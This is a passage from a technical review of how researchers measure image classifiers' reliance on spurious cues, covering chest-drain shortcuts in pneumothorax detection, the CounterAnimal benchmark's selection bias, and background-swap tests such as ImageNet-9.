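Newer models show the same pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six medical models based on CLIP without giving them labelled examples. Five detected pneumothorax better on X-rays with drains than on those without, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a measure that adjusts for how common the disease is. According to the abstract, all six models did better with drains, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. That model's AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose on X-rays without drains.

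Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of MedCLIP, one of the same six models, and its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The classifier could still rely on drains. Their drain group includes X-rays with and without pneumothorax, and all of them supposedly show a drain. If a drain raises every score in the group by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

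The drain labels add to the uncertainty. People had annotated drains only in the images with pneumothorax, so a network labelled the rest. It found drains in 46% of them, while Rueckel and colleagues found tubes in only 12.7% of their controls. This difference suggests that the network produced many false positives. Pedersen and colleagues also checked five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

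Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, offer better evidence that the drain itself matters. They trained networks on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. Their test set had 100 X-rays, divided equally among the four combinations of disease and drain. One network's AUC was 0.995 on the images where disease and drain were both present or both absent, and 0.226, far below chance, on the images with only one of them.

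They then corrected the network's scores separately for X-rays with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both. Both AUCs became 0.73. The correction changed neither the X-rays nor the network's internal features, so hard images cannot explain the rise from 0.226. The match between the two AUCs is less informative. Raising the scores of all drain-free X-rays raises one AUC and lowers the other, so some correction of this kind will always make them equal, even if one set of images is harder.

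### Matching and reweighting

The most direct check is to compare images that are alike in the factors a researcher can measure. In the mountain bike example, comparing only bikes in clear view gives 94% and 86%, and comparing only hidden ones gives 74% and 66%. Both differences are 8 points, the true cue effect. Reweighting uses all the images at once. For factors that divide the images into groups $k$, it replaces counter-group accuracy with

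$$A_{\text{reweighted}} = \sum_k \pi_k\, A_{\text{counter},k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of group $k$ among the images with the cue. In the example this is 82%.

A researcher can also build the matching into the test set. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares demographic groups and warns that a performance gap between them may only reflect differences in their illnesses. Its remedy is to sample the same combinations of findings and labels for every group.

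Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used matching to explain why earlier networks had detected pneumothorax with different accuracy in men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, another public X-ray collection, drains were more common in men than in women among people without pneumothorax (23.0% against 14.7%). The difference in AUC between the sexes was significant on the natural test set, but not after they equalised the share of drains. They conclude that drains explain most of the difference. This is plausible, but losing significance is weaker evidence than showing that the difference is close to zero, and they did not test whether other illnesses contributed.

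Matching controls only for factors someone has measured. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting by recorded attributes misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records don't contain. Web photographs have even fewer records, so a researcher would have to measure object size, visibility and lighting.

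Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a counter group of 100 bikes, only 20 are in clear view, but they now get 80% of the weight. This raises the standard error of counter-group accuracy from about 4.6 to 6.3 points. If no bike without a track is in clear view, reweighting is impossible, and the comparison has to leave out most of the images that have the cue.

Some factors should stay unmatched when the evaluator wants to measure the total effect of changing the background. For example, the contrast between a bear and its background depends on the snow, so matching on contrast would remove part of the snow's effect. An evaluator who wants to know only how the model treats snow as evidence for a polar bear may still want to match on contrast.

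### Placebo filters

A placebo filter removes images that show a harmless attribute, rather than those that show the cue. It uses the same detector and removes the same share of each class, since the full-set gap grows with the share removed. If removing 60% of the mountain bike images because they show a track produces a gap of 12 points, and removing 60% because they show an irrelevant attribute produces a gap of 5 points, the filtering probably accounts for some of the 12. A similarity filter that tends to discard clear pictures would cause this, as would a change in the mix of classes. Several placebo attributes are better than one, because they show how much such gaps vary.

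Removing images at random is a weaker test. It shows how large a gap chance can produce, as Hosseini and colleagues' random baseline does, but it leaves the images' mix of sizes and poses unchanged on average, so it does not test whether their composition affects the gap.

It is hard to be sure that an attribute is harmless. Kang and colleagues name watermarks among the common sources of predictions that depend on something other than the object, even though a photographer's watermark seems irrelevant to what a picture shows. Likewise, nobody looking at the MRI scans of Won and colleagues would have suspected that field strength mattered.

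A placebo test can reveal a fault in the filtering, but even a gap of zero does not rule out differences tied to the cue itself. Images with tracks tend to show bikes clearly because of where people ride and store bikes, and a placebo attribute unrelated to tracks will not reproduce that connection.

### Reference models

As a reference, researchers can train the same kind of network on data in which the cue and the class are unrelated. This model should show only the composition effect. In the mountain bike example, it might score 82% on the pictures with a track and 70% on the rest. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the tested model's 20-point difference leaves the 8 points that come from the cue.

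Won and colleagues did this with their breast scans. They set aside 150 patients for testing and trained two types of network on the rest. When the scanner's field strength had no special connection with tumours in the training data, the networks reached 77% and 79% accuracy on the test patients, even with the smallest of three training sets (6,490 images). When all the tumour images in training came from scanners of one field strength and all the others from scanners of another, accuracy was 52% and 55%, despite a larger training set (9,562 images). Both pairs of networks were tested on the same patients, so hard images cannot explain the fall of about 25 points. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results.

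A comparison on chest X-rays gives similar evidence. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) used CheXpert images in which a medical device of any kind went with the diagnosis about 98% of the time in training. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its vectors. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of disease and device was 35.6%. Giving more weight to the rare combinations in training raised it to 71.0% on the same test images, still 9 points below the average of 80.0%. The remaining gap could come from harder images or from continued reliance on the device, and the experiment does not separate the two.

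A reference model is useful only if it is about as capable as the tested one. Rueckel and colleagues trained a second network with outlines showing where the lung had come away from the chest wall, and the difference between cases with and without a tube shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. But the second network's overall AUC was also much higher, at 0.877 against 0.726. A better network loses less performance on hard images, so the 0.105 reduction does not measure only the change in reliance on tubes.

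Breaking the correlation can reduce the amount of training data, which creates the opposite problem. In another of Won and colleagues' experiments, ethnicity was correlated with the diagnosis, and test accuracy was 5 to 8 points below the reference networks. Those networks also had fewer images to learn from, 4,974 against 6,490, so the smaller set may explain part of the shortfall. A proper reference for CLIP would require finding the cue in hundreds of millions of captioned images and retraining the whole model.

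### Human accuracy on the same images

Testing people on a counter group can show whether its objects are recognisable at all. Rudolph and colleagues had doctors read 563 emergency X-rays of upright patients, none with a tube. For pneumothorax, the joint judgement of three trainee radiologists had an AUC of 0.964, and that of three trainees from other specialties had an AUC of 0.837. CheXNet reached 0.719 on the same X-rays, compared with 0.889 in its original evaluation. The tube-free X-rays therefore contained enough information for a much better result than CheXNet's.

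The comparison somewhat favours the trainees, because three senior radiologists decided the right answers by looking at the same X-rays. A pneumothorax that no person could see would count as absent. More importantly, the doctors did not read a matching set of X-rays with tubes. Their results show that people can read the counter group, but not whether people have a performance gap between the two groups like the model's.

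Even with both sets, the result of comparing the model's loss with the human one depends on the scale. Suppose a model scores 90% with the cue and 70% without, and people score 97% and 91%. The model loses 20 points and people lose 6, so subtracting leaves 14 points that seem to be due to reliance on the cue. But the error rate triples for both, from 10% to 30% for the model and from 3% to 9% for people, so by that measure the model's loss is no larger than the human one.

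People also use surroundings to recognize objects, so the missing cue can cause part of their own gap. Showing them only the cropped object would reduce this effect, although cropping also changes the task. Images that are hard for people may also be easy for a network, or the reverse, as the MRI scans show. If people do just as well on the counter group as on other images, that is good evidence against hidden objects and wrong labels, but weaker evidence against differences in camera, contrast or processing that people hardly notice.

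## When the groups are chosen by a model's own errors

Placebo filters, reference models and human readers are useful checks when the evaluator formed the two groups without looking at any model's answers. Wang and colleagues, however, built CounterAnimal, the source of the polar bear figures, by running a CLIP model on their wildlife photographs and picking the backgrounds on which it did best and worst. They then reported the gap between those backgrounds for that model and for others. Picking groups this way makes the gap larger and affects which kinds of model look robust.

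### Building CounterAnimal

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. Wang and colleagues searched it for animals on ImageNet's list of classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They then removed by hand any photographs that showed the wrong animal, had damaged or missing pixels, contained more than one kind of object, or showed an animal that was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame.

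Next, the team labelled the background of each remaining photograph with one of 14 categories: ground, water, earth, sand, snow, grass, human, sky, road, rock, shrub, indoor, tree or outdoor. "Human" covers animals photographed on someone's hand. The categories overlap, as with a rock in a meadow, so the team left out photographs that were hard to assign.

The last step used a model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into square patches. The letter gives the network's size (B, L, H and G, from smaller to larger), and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. Wang and colleagues had the model choose among the 1,000 ImageNet names and computed its accuracy for each animal on each background. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than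 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the common group, and the one with the lowest became the counter group. The result has 45 classes, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs, or about 159 and 132 per class.

The names "common" and "counter" come from the team's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, where they write that the drops "quantify the reliance of models on spurious features". The final paper's names, "easy" and "hard", describe the selection better, because the team assigned backgrounds to groups by model accuracy, regardless of how often each background appeared.

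The table covers ten of the 28 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested. It gives each model's accuracy, averaged over classes, in per cent and its common-group gap in percentage points. LAION-2B is a larger version of LAION-400M. DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are web collections filtered strictly for quality.

| Model | Training data | Common | Counter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selected the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
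| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.94 | 48.74 | 24.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 75.96 | 53.74 | 22.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90 | 63.31 | 17.59 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ViT-H/14, larger input images | DFN-5B | 90.23 | 83.67 | 6.56 |

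All 28 models did worse on the counter group, and the model whose errors were used to choose the groups had the largest gap. Pooling the photographs instead of averaging over classes raises that model's gap to 35.08 points.

The selecting model's gap varies widely between animals, from 10.01 points for the king snake to 67.65 for the water snake, which the model recognised in 68.87% of pictures with water and 1.23% of pictures on the ground. The water snake may be a special case because the sentence for its class contains the word "water", so a picture of water could match that sentence fairly well whatever animal it shows. The model would still be relying on the background, but partly because of the label's wording. Replacing the snake's name with its Latin name would test this.

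### Picking the extremes

Suppose a model recognises an animal 60% of the time on each of four backgrounds, and a researcher tests it on 130 photographs per background. The measured accuracies will still differ, because some sets will happen to contain more difficult photographs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four such values is about 2.06 standard errors, or 8.9 points. A researcher who labels the highest-scoring background "common" and the lowest-scoring one "counter" will, on average, report a gap of this size even though the background makes no difference.

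The inflation grows with the number of backgrounds. It is 4.8 points with two backgrounds, 10.9 with six and 14.6 with fourteen.

A 5-point threshold gives little protection against gaps that arise by chance. In the example with four backgrounds, about 84% of animals would pass it by chance, with an average gap of about 10 points. Averaging over many animals doesn't help, because the researcher always subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest, so the gaps are never negative and can't cancel as chance errors normally do. With 45 such animals, the average gap would be about 9 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

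Wang and colleagues give no error bars because, they say, they used fixed models and the complete dataset, so nothing in the experiment was random. But the selection depends on which photographs people happened to upload, and that is random.

However, chance cannot explain most of a 30-point gap. When accuracy really differs between backgrounds, the backgrounds with the highest and lowest measured accuracy are mostly those with the highest and lowest real accuracy, so luck adds less to the gap. Suppose the real accuracies on four backgrounds are normally distributed, with enough spread to produce an observed gap of 30 points on average. With 130 photographs per background, luck would account for only about 3 of those points, and new photographs of the same animals on the same backgrounds would show a gap of about 27 points.

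Selection can also inflate the gap in two ways that new photographs would not reveal. First, it favours backgrounds that are difficult for this particular model and prompt. These weaknesses are real but may not occur in other models. Second, it favours backgrounds that come with difficult photographs. In six of the 45 classes, all birds, one of the two backgrounds is the sky. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, while a vulture in a tree is perched, and the selecting model's accuracy was 87.76% on sky and 41.84% on trees. If perched vultures are harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the tree, choosing the background with the lowest accuracy will still select trees. Selecting by accuracy therefore favours large composition effects as much as large cue effects.

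### Do other models confirm the gap?

Wang and colleagues say they designed their dataset to favour finding faults in CLIP, and they defend this choice with several further tests.

Wang and colleagues' main reply is that other CLIP models also do worse on the counter group. They publish results by animal for four models besides the one used to select the groups, and accuracy was lower on the counter group in 176 of the 180 comparisons. The largest exception is the beaver, where a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data did 9.27 points better on the counter group. They acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted to the selecting model in such cases.

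This shows that many models share the selecting model's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that the background causes them, because every model was tested on the same photographs. If the counter group for some animal contains many blurred or awkward pictures, by chance or because of where they were taken, all the models will do worse on it.

Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduces the gap by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 points for ViT-L/14, but by 6.0 points for ViT-B/32, the architecture used to select the groups. Roughly 4 to 5 points of that last reduction probably come from the selection.

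The choice of prompt seems to account for most of this. Wang and colleagues selected the groups using the usual single sentence for each class, then later retested the models with OpenAI's 80 sentences, averaging the text vectors for each class. This reduced the gap for the model used to select the groups from 30.18 to 23.46 points. With these prompts, LAION-2B reduces the gap by 3.2 points for ViT-B/32 and by about 2 for the other two designs, a difference of only about 1 point. This fits their conclusion that the selection overfitted mainly to the prompt and much less to the model.

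Wang and colleagues also made a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to choose the best and worst backgrounds. The ResNet-50's gap was 15.37 points on CounterAnimal and 27.74 on CounterAnimal-I. The gaps of the other 14 ImageNet models rose by 5 to 10 points, while the gap of the model used to choose backgrounds for CounterAnimal fell from 30.18 to 19.71.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works for any kind of model, and that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features because their training data differ. They may be right, but selection alone would also produce this result. If a family of models make similar mistakes, they will have larger gaps on groups chosen from one member's mistakes, whether or not those mistakes involve the background.

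The choice of backgrounds depends partly on the model. For nine animals, the paper compares the pairs chosen using the two models' errors. The common background, which is the easiest, is the same for eight of them, but the counter background, which is the hardest, differs for seven. When several backgrounds are about equally hard, small differences between models or photographs are enough to change which one is hardest.

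The most useful reply is a count of backgrounds in web images, which does not depend on model accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a search tool for LAION-5B, a still larger web collection, to find the 100 images closest to each animal's name. For polar bears, 17 showed snow and one showed grass. The common group's background was the more frequent one for 36 of the 44 animals they list. This is fairly good evidence that models do better on backgrounds that are frequent on the web, as we would expect if they relied on backgrounds.

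Many of the counts are very small, though (one flamingo on water and none against the sky), and the row for the vulture lists different backgrounds from those in the dataset. If the tool ranks images by CLIP similarity, it may also favour the backgrounds that CLIP associates with the name. Beavers are one of the eight exceptions. They appeared about as often on grass (7) as in water (6), and they are the animal for which two of the other models had no gap. Water snakes follow the general pattern only narrowly, with 34 images in water and 29 on the ground. A difference that small can hardly explain their gap of 67.65 points, and the word "water" in their name remains a plausible cause.

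### Selecting on one half, measuring on the other

A researcher can remove the inflation due to chance by randomly splitting the photographs of each animal on each background into two halves. The researcher uses the model's accuracy on one half to pick the best and worst backgrounds, then measures the gap between them on the other half. If the four backgrounds in the earlier example are equally hard, the background that scored lowest by chance in the first half is no more likely than the others to score lowest in the second, so the expected gap is zero.

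Splitting the photographs in half makes the estimates less precise. With 65 photographs on each background instead of 130, the standard error of the gap is about 8.6 points for one animal, but only about 1.3 for an average over 45 animals. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the precision. Photographs of the same animal by the same person need to go into the same half, because otherwise an unusually difficult individual would count in both.

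CounterAnimal's background pairs are already public, so it would be simpler to keep them and collect newer photographs from iNaturalist. Those photographs did not exist when the pairs were selected, so their chance features could not have influenced the selection.

Neither remedy removes composition effects. If vultures in trees are always harder to recognise, they will be harder in both halves and in next year's photographs. To reduce these effects, it is better to choose the backgrounds without a model, for example by how often they appear with the animal in the training data. The two groups could still differ in difficulty, but they would not have been selected for that difference.

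### Are ImageNet models more robust?

Besides the CLIP models, Wang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled images. These classifiers' gaps ranged from 7.65 to 20.31 points, mostly smaller than CLIP's, and the team concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. This contradicts an influential earlier claim by Radford and colleagues that zero-shot CLIP reduces the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on other natural image collections by up to 75% compared with ImageNet models.

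The models are hard to compare because they differ in accuracy, and the size of a gap depends on accuracy. The next table shows the loss on the counter group in three ways. The weakest model is a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on 14 million images from DataComp. AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, and ConvNeXt-L is a much stronger design from 2022.

| Model | Common | Counter | Gap in points | Share of accuracy lost | Errors multiplied by |
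|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 14 million images | 25.91 | 11.65 | 14.3 | 55% | 1.2 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 59.56 | 39.24 | 20.3 | 34% | 1.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.1 | 18% | 2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.7 | 9% | 1.7 |

The CLIP model trained on 14 million images has a smaller gap than OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but it loses more than half of its accuracy. It is the most robust of the four if robustness is measured by the growth in errors. A version trained on only 1.4 million images had a gap of 0.01 points because it recognised almost nothing on any background.

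A similar effect, called a ceiling effect, occurs at the top of the scale. A model that recognises nearly every animal makes few errors even on the counter group, so its gap has to be small even if it uses the background somewhat. Multimodal language models show the opposite problem. When choosing from 20 names, LLaVA-1.5 had a gap of 9.97 points, smaller than that of most CLIP models, but it started from an accuracy of 40.06% and lost a quarter of it.

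Effective robustness is meant to correct for differences in accuracy. The researcher first plots accuracy on the shifted test set against accuracy on the ordinary one for a family of reference models, and fits a line. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{counter}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{common}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ gives the counter-group accuracy that the line predicts for a model with the same common-group accuracy. Radford and colleagues distinguish this from relative robustness, which is any improvement in accuracy on the shifted set, including the improvement that simply comes with a better model.

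On CounterAnimal, an ImageNet-trained VGG-11 scores 73.37% on the common group and 56.12% on the counter group. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scores 84.97% and 74.98%. Between these two models, each additional point on the common group goes with about 1.6 points on the counter group, so the gap shrinks from 17.25 to 9.99 points. Any more accurate ImageNet model should therefore have a smaller gap, so a smaller gap does not show that a model is unusually robust.

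The simplest way to apply this idea is to compare models that are about equally accurate on the common group. Then the choice between absolute and relative losses hardly matters either. The last column of the table is the CLIP model's counter-group accuracy minus the ImageNet model's, in percentage points.

| CLIP model | Common → counter | ImageNet model | Common → counter | Difference on counter group |
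|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.08 → 56.56 | VGG-11 | 73.37 → 56.12 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 72.94 → 48.74 | VGG-11 | 73.37 → 56.12 | −7.4 |
| ResNet-50×64 (OpenAI) | 80.25 → 66.77 | ViT-B/32 | 79.84 → 64.36 | +2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp-1B) | 80.36 → 64.24 | ViT-B/32 | 79.84 → 64.36 | −0.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.38 → 70.28 | ViT-B/16 | 84.97 → 74.98 | −4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (DFN-2B) | 85.03 → 70.61 | ViT-B/16 | 84.97 → 74.98 | −4.4 |
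| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 89.29 → 79.90 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.12 → 81.47 | −1.6 |

The result depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 does as well as VGG-11, but its ViT-L/14 does 4.7 points worse than an ImageNet model of the same accuracy. The comparison between the two ViT-B/16 models is perhaps the most informative, since they have the same design and nearly the same common-group accuracy and differ mainly in training. The CLIP version is 4.4 points behind the ImageNet version. But the CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B has a smaller gap than any other CLIP model or any ImageNet model, and a higher counter-group accuracy than any of the ImageNet models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

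Matching by accuracy also complicates Wang and colleagues' finding that larger CLIP models are more robust, which they report holds for effective robustness too. The gap does shrink slightly, from 16.52 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to 15.10 for its ViT-L/14. But the larger model is less robust when each is compared with an equally accurate ImageNet model, because the smaller model does about as well as its match and the larger one does much worse.

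The finding that more training data makes little difference fits earlier evidence. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites experiments in which training on a random subset of the data changed accuracy but not effective robustness. A larger sample from the same source contains the same correlations. Filtered collections such as DataComp may change the correlations, but CLIP models trained on them are also more accurate, and higher accuracy alone shrinks the gap.

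### Which model chose the test?

Comparing a CLIP model with an ImageNet model is unfair even when they have equal accuracy on the common group, because that group is the set of backgrounds on which a CLIP model did best. CLIP models that make similar errors will score higher on the common group, and lower on the counter group, than their general ability would suggest. Choosing the groups this way does not raise an ImageNet model's common-group score or lower its counter-group score.

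The results differ on CounterAnimal-I, where the ImageNet ResNet-50's errors were used to choose the groups. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 falls from 73.46% on the common group to 56.56% on the counter group, while VGG-11's falls from 73.82% to 46.66%. The CLIP model is about 10 points ahead on this counter group, whereas the two were level on the earlier one. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (81.67% to 67.55%) is similarly about 8 points ahead of an ImageNet ResNet-101 (82.35% to 59.46%).

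CLIP and ImageNet models each look worse when the backgrounds are selected using a model of their own kind. Wang and colleagues object to earlier benchmarks because researchers built them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which made CLIP look good. Their own dataset has the opposite bias, but it does show that CLIP's earlier advantage is not universal. Determining which family is more robust in general would require groups selected without using either.

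A related problem arises in choosing the ordinary test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that researchers usually take ImageNet as the starting point, although it resembles the training data of some models much more than that of others. The proposed remedy is to use several ordinary test sets, which together cover the training data of all the models, and to predict accuracy on the shifted set from all of them at once. With two test sets the line becomes a plane:

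$$\beta(f) = b_0 + b_1 A_1(f) + b_2 A_2(f)$$

These predictions were usually more accurate than those from a single test set, including for zero-shot CLIP. For CounterAnimal, the two test sets could be ImageNet's test images and a held-out sample of captioned web images. Using both would give a fairer estimate of each model's general ability than the common group does, but it would not correct the bias in how the counter group was chosen.

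### Sorting the errors by heatmap

Researchers still commonly attribute the CounterAnimal gap to reliance on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, describes the gap as showing that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested this explanation in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) by examining which part of the image caused each error.

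Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance, works on the patches into which a Vision Transformer divides an image. The network computes a vector for every patch, along with one vector for the image as a whole, which gathers information from the patches and which CLIP compares with the text. The method first groups patches with similar vectors into $K$ clusters (seven in the published examples), so that one cluster might cover the bird and another the water. It then blocks one cluster at a time, by preventing every layer of the network from drawing on those patches, and records how much the similarity $s$ between image and text falls:

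$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, and $w_k$ is that cluster's importance. Colouring each patch by the importance of its cluster gives a heatmap. Older methods cover parts of the picture with black squares or noise, and the covering itself may distort the network's output. Blocking patches inside the network avoids this problem.

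Agarwal and colleagues checked that the highlighted regions matter. They gradually replaced pixels in ImageNet images with noise, starting with those the heatmap ranked most important, and tracked how fast top-1 accuracy fell. Accuracy averaged 0.18 with their heatmaps and 0.25 with those of the best earlier method, so their heatmaps ranked the decisive pixels higher.

To sort the errors, they made a heatmap for the wrong class CLIP had chosen and used a segmentation program, GroundedSAM, to outline the foreground and background. If the heatmap overlapped more with the background, the error counted as background-driven. Otherwise, it counted as foreground-driven. For the foreground-driven errors, they gave GPT-4o the names of the right and wrong classes and asked whether the two look alike, to identify fine-grained confusions such as mistaking a siamang for a chimpanzee.

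CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the counter photographs. The background-driven share was 6.23% on the common group and 7.26% on the counter group. Agarwal and colleagues do not state clearly whether these are shares of all photographs or of the errors, but they must be shares of the errors, because fine-grained confusions, counted the same way, were 60.4% on CounterAnimal, which is higher than the model's error rate on either group.

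Multiplying the two figures gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of all common photographs and 3.4% of all counter photographs. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. (Wang and colleagues' pooled results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 give a similar error rate on the counter group but one about 6 points lower on the common group, so the two teams' set-ups probably differed in some way.)

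Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable way to detect reliance on backgrounds, and that most errors have other causes, such as viewpoint, size and confusion between similar animals. They suggest that flamingos are harder to classify in the counter group because of their poses. The common background for flamingos is water and the counter background is sky, so the common group shows mostly standing birds and the counter group shows mostly flying ones.

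Wang and colleagues' results support the point about similar animals. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 names the right animal in 56.56% of the counter photographs when it gives one answer and in 88.21% when it gives five, and the gap falls from 16.52 to 6.53 points. For most of the counter photographs it got wrong with one answer, the right name was among its next four.

The sorting probably misses some background-driven errors. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM to outline the animal and any "foreground objects", so that a distracting bucket would count as foreground. In three of CounterAnimal's classes, the counter background is a person, so GroundedSAM may well have outlined a person's hand along with a beetle. It could also have counted a tree trunk or a rock as foreground. The animal also fills most of the frame in CounterAnimal's photographs, so even a heatmap placed at random would overlap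 mainly with the animal. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects in COVAR, their own set of edited images, the background-driven share of errors roughly doubled. This could reflect greater reliance on the background, the larger area it covered, or both.

### Errors caused by a missing background

A more serious objection is that the method looks for backgrounds that push the model towards a wrong answer, while the counter group is supposed to show what happens when a helpful background is gone. When the model makes an error because a helpful background is missing, the heatmap can lie entirely on the animal.

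Suppose a model adds up evidence for each class. In a hypothetical image, a flamingo contributes 5.0 to "flamingo" and 5.5 to "spoonbill", a similar bird. Water adds 1.0 to "flamingo", and sky adds nothing to either class. The model then labels the bird correctly on water, by 6.0 to 5.5, but labels it "spoonbill" against the sky, by 5.5 to 5.0. Because the sky added nothing, the heatmap for "spoonbill" covers only the bird, and GPT-4o would describe the two birds as looking alike. The error therefore counts as a fine-grained confusion, although the model would have been right if the water had been there.

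The small number of background-driven errors is therefore good evidence that misleading backgrounds cause little of the gap, but much weaker evidence about whether missing backgrounds do. Fine-grained confusions are the errors where one would expect a missing background to matter, because a little extra evidence is enough to decide between two animals that look alike.

The correct answers on the common group would be more informative than the errors on the counter group. Agarwal and colleagues describe a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams, that CLIP recognised mainly from the water around it. If blocking the background made many such correct answers wrong, the common group's high accuracy would depend on the background, and the counter group would show how the model performs without it.

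*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports CounterAnimal results for OCCAM, a method that uses a mask to isolate the object before a CLIP model classifies it. If the missing background caused the whole accuracy gap between the two groups, isolating the animals in both should close it. For some models the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. The paper concludes that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the gaps.

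For these two models, most of the gap probably comes from the animals' poses and visibility, or from other differences between the photographs. Both are among the most accurate CLIP models, so the result may not hold for the weaker model that selected the groups. Masks can also be less accurate when an animal sits among leaves than on open ground. This would lower the models' accuracy more on one group than the other and could hide a real reduction in the gap.

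## Tests that edit, isolate or contradict the cue

A counter group contains different photographs from the set it is compared with. If those photographs are harder to classify, the lower accuracy can look like reliance on the cue. Researchers can avoid this by changing the background behind the same object. They can also show the classifier the cue without the object, or put the object on a background from another class. These tests provide information that a filtered subset cannot, but they can also introduce new errors.

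### The same object on another background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) builds a test of this kind from ImageNet photographs. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images each. A program cuts out the object and pastes it onto a background from another photograph. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a random photograph of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

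Both versions contain the same objects, so differences in pose, size or subtype do not contribute to the background gap. The gap estimates how much accuracy a classifier loses when the objects' backgrounds stop matching their class.

The results for ResNet-50, a standard network design, show why comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would be misleading. Xiao and colleagues tested one version trained on all of ImageNet and another on only the nine classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the background gap in percentage points.

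| Training | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

The network trained on nine classes appears to rely more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network, although both lose about 20 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, so most of its loss comes from cutting and pasting, or from losing the object's own scene. The nine-class network loses only 6.4 points on Mixed-Same, and its background gap, the further loss from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, is more than twice the ImageNet network's.

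The gap was 6 to 14 points across the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points across those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained much of the difference.

They also trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background does not predict the class. This network was almost equally accurate on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is good evidence that the Mixed-Rand images are not harder in themselves and that the other networks' gaps come from what they learned about backgrounds.

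The background gap still differs from the effect of a missing cue. If all nine classes are equally likely, eight in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds come from a wrong class and may make the classifier more likely to predict that class. The test also replaces the whole background, so it cannot show whether a bird classifier relied on the branches or on the sky. Filtering images for one named cue might separate the two.

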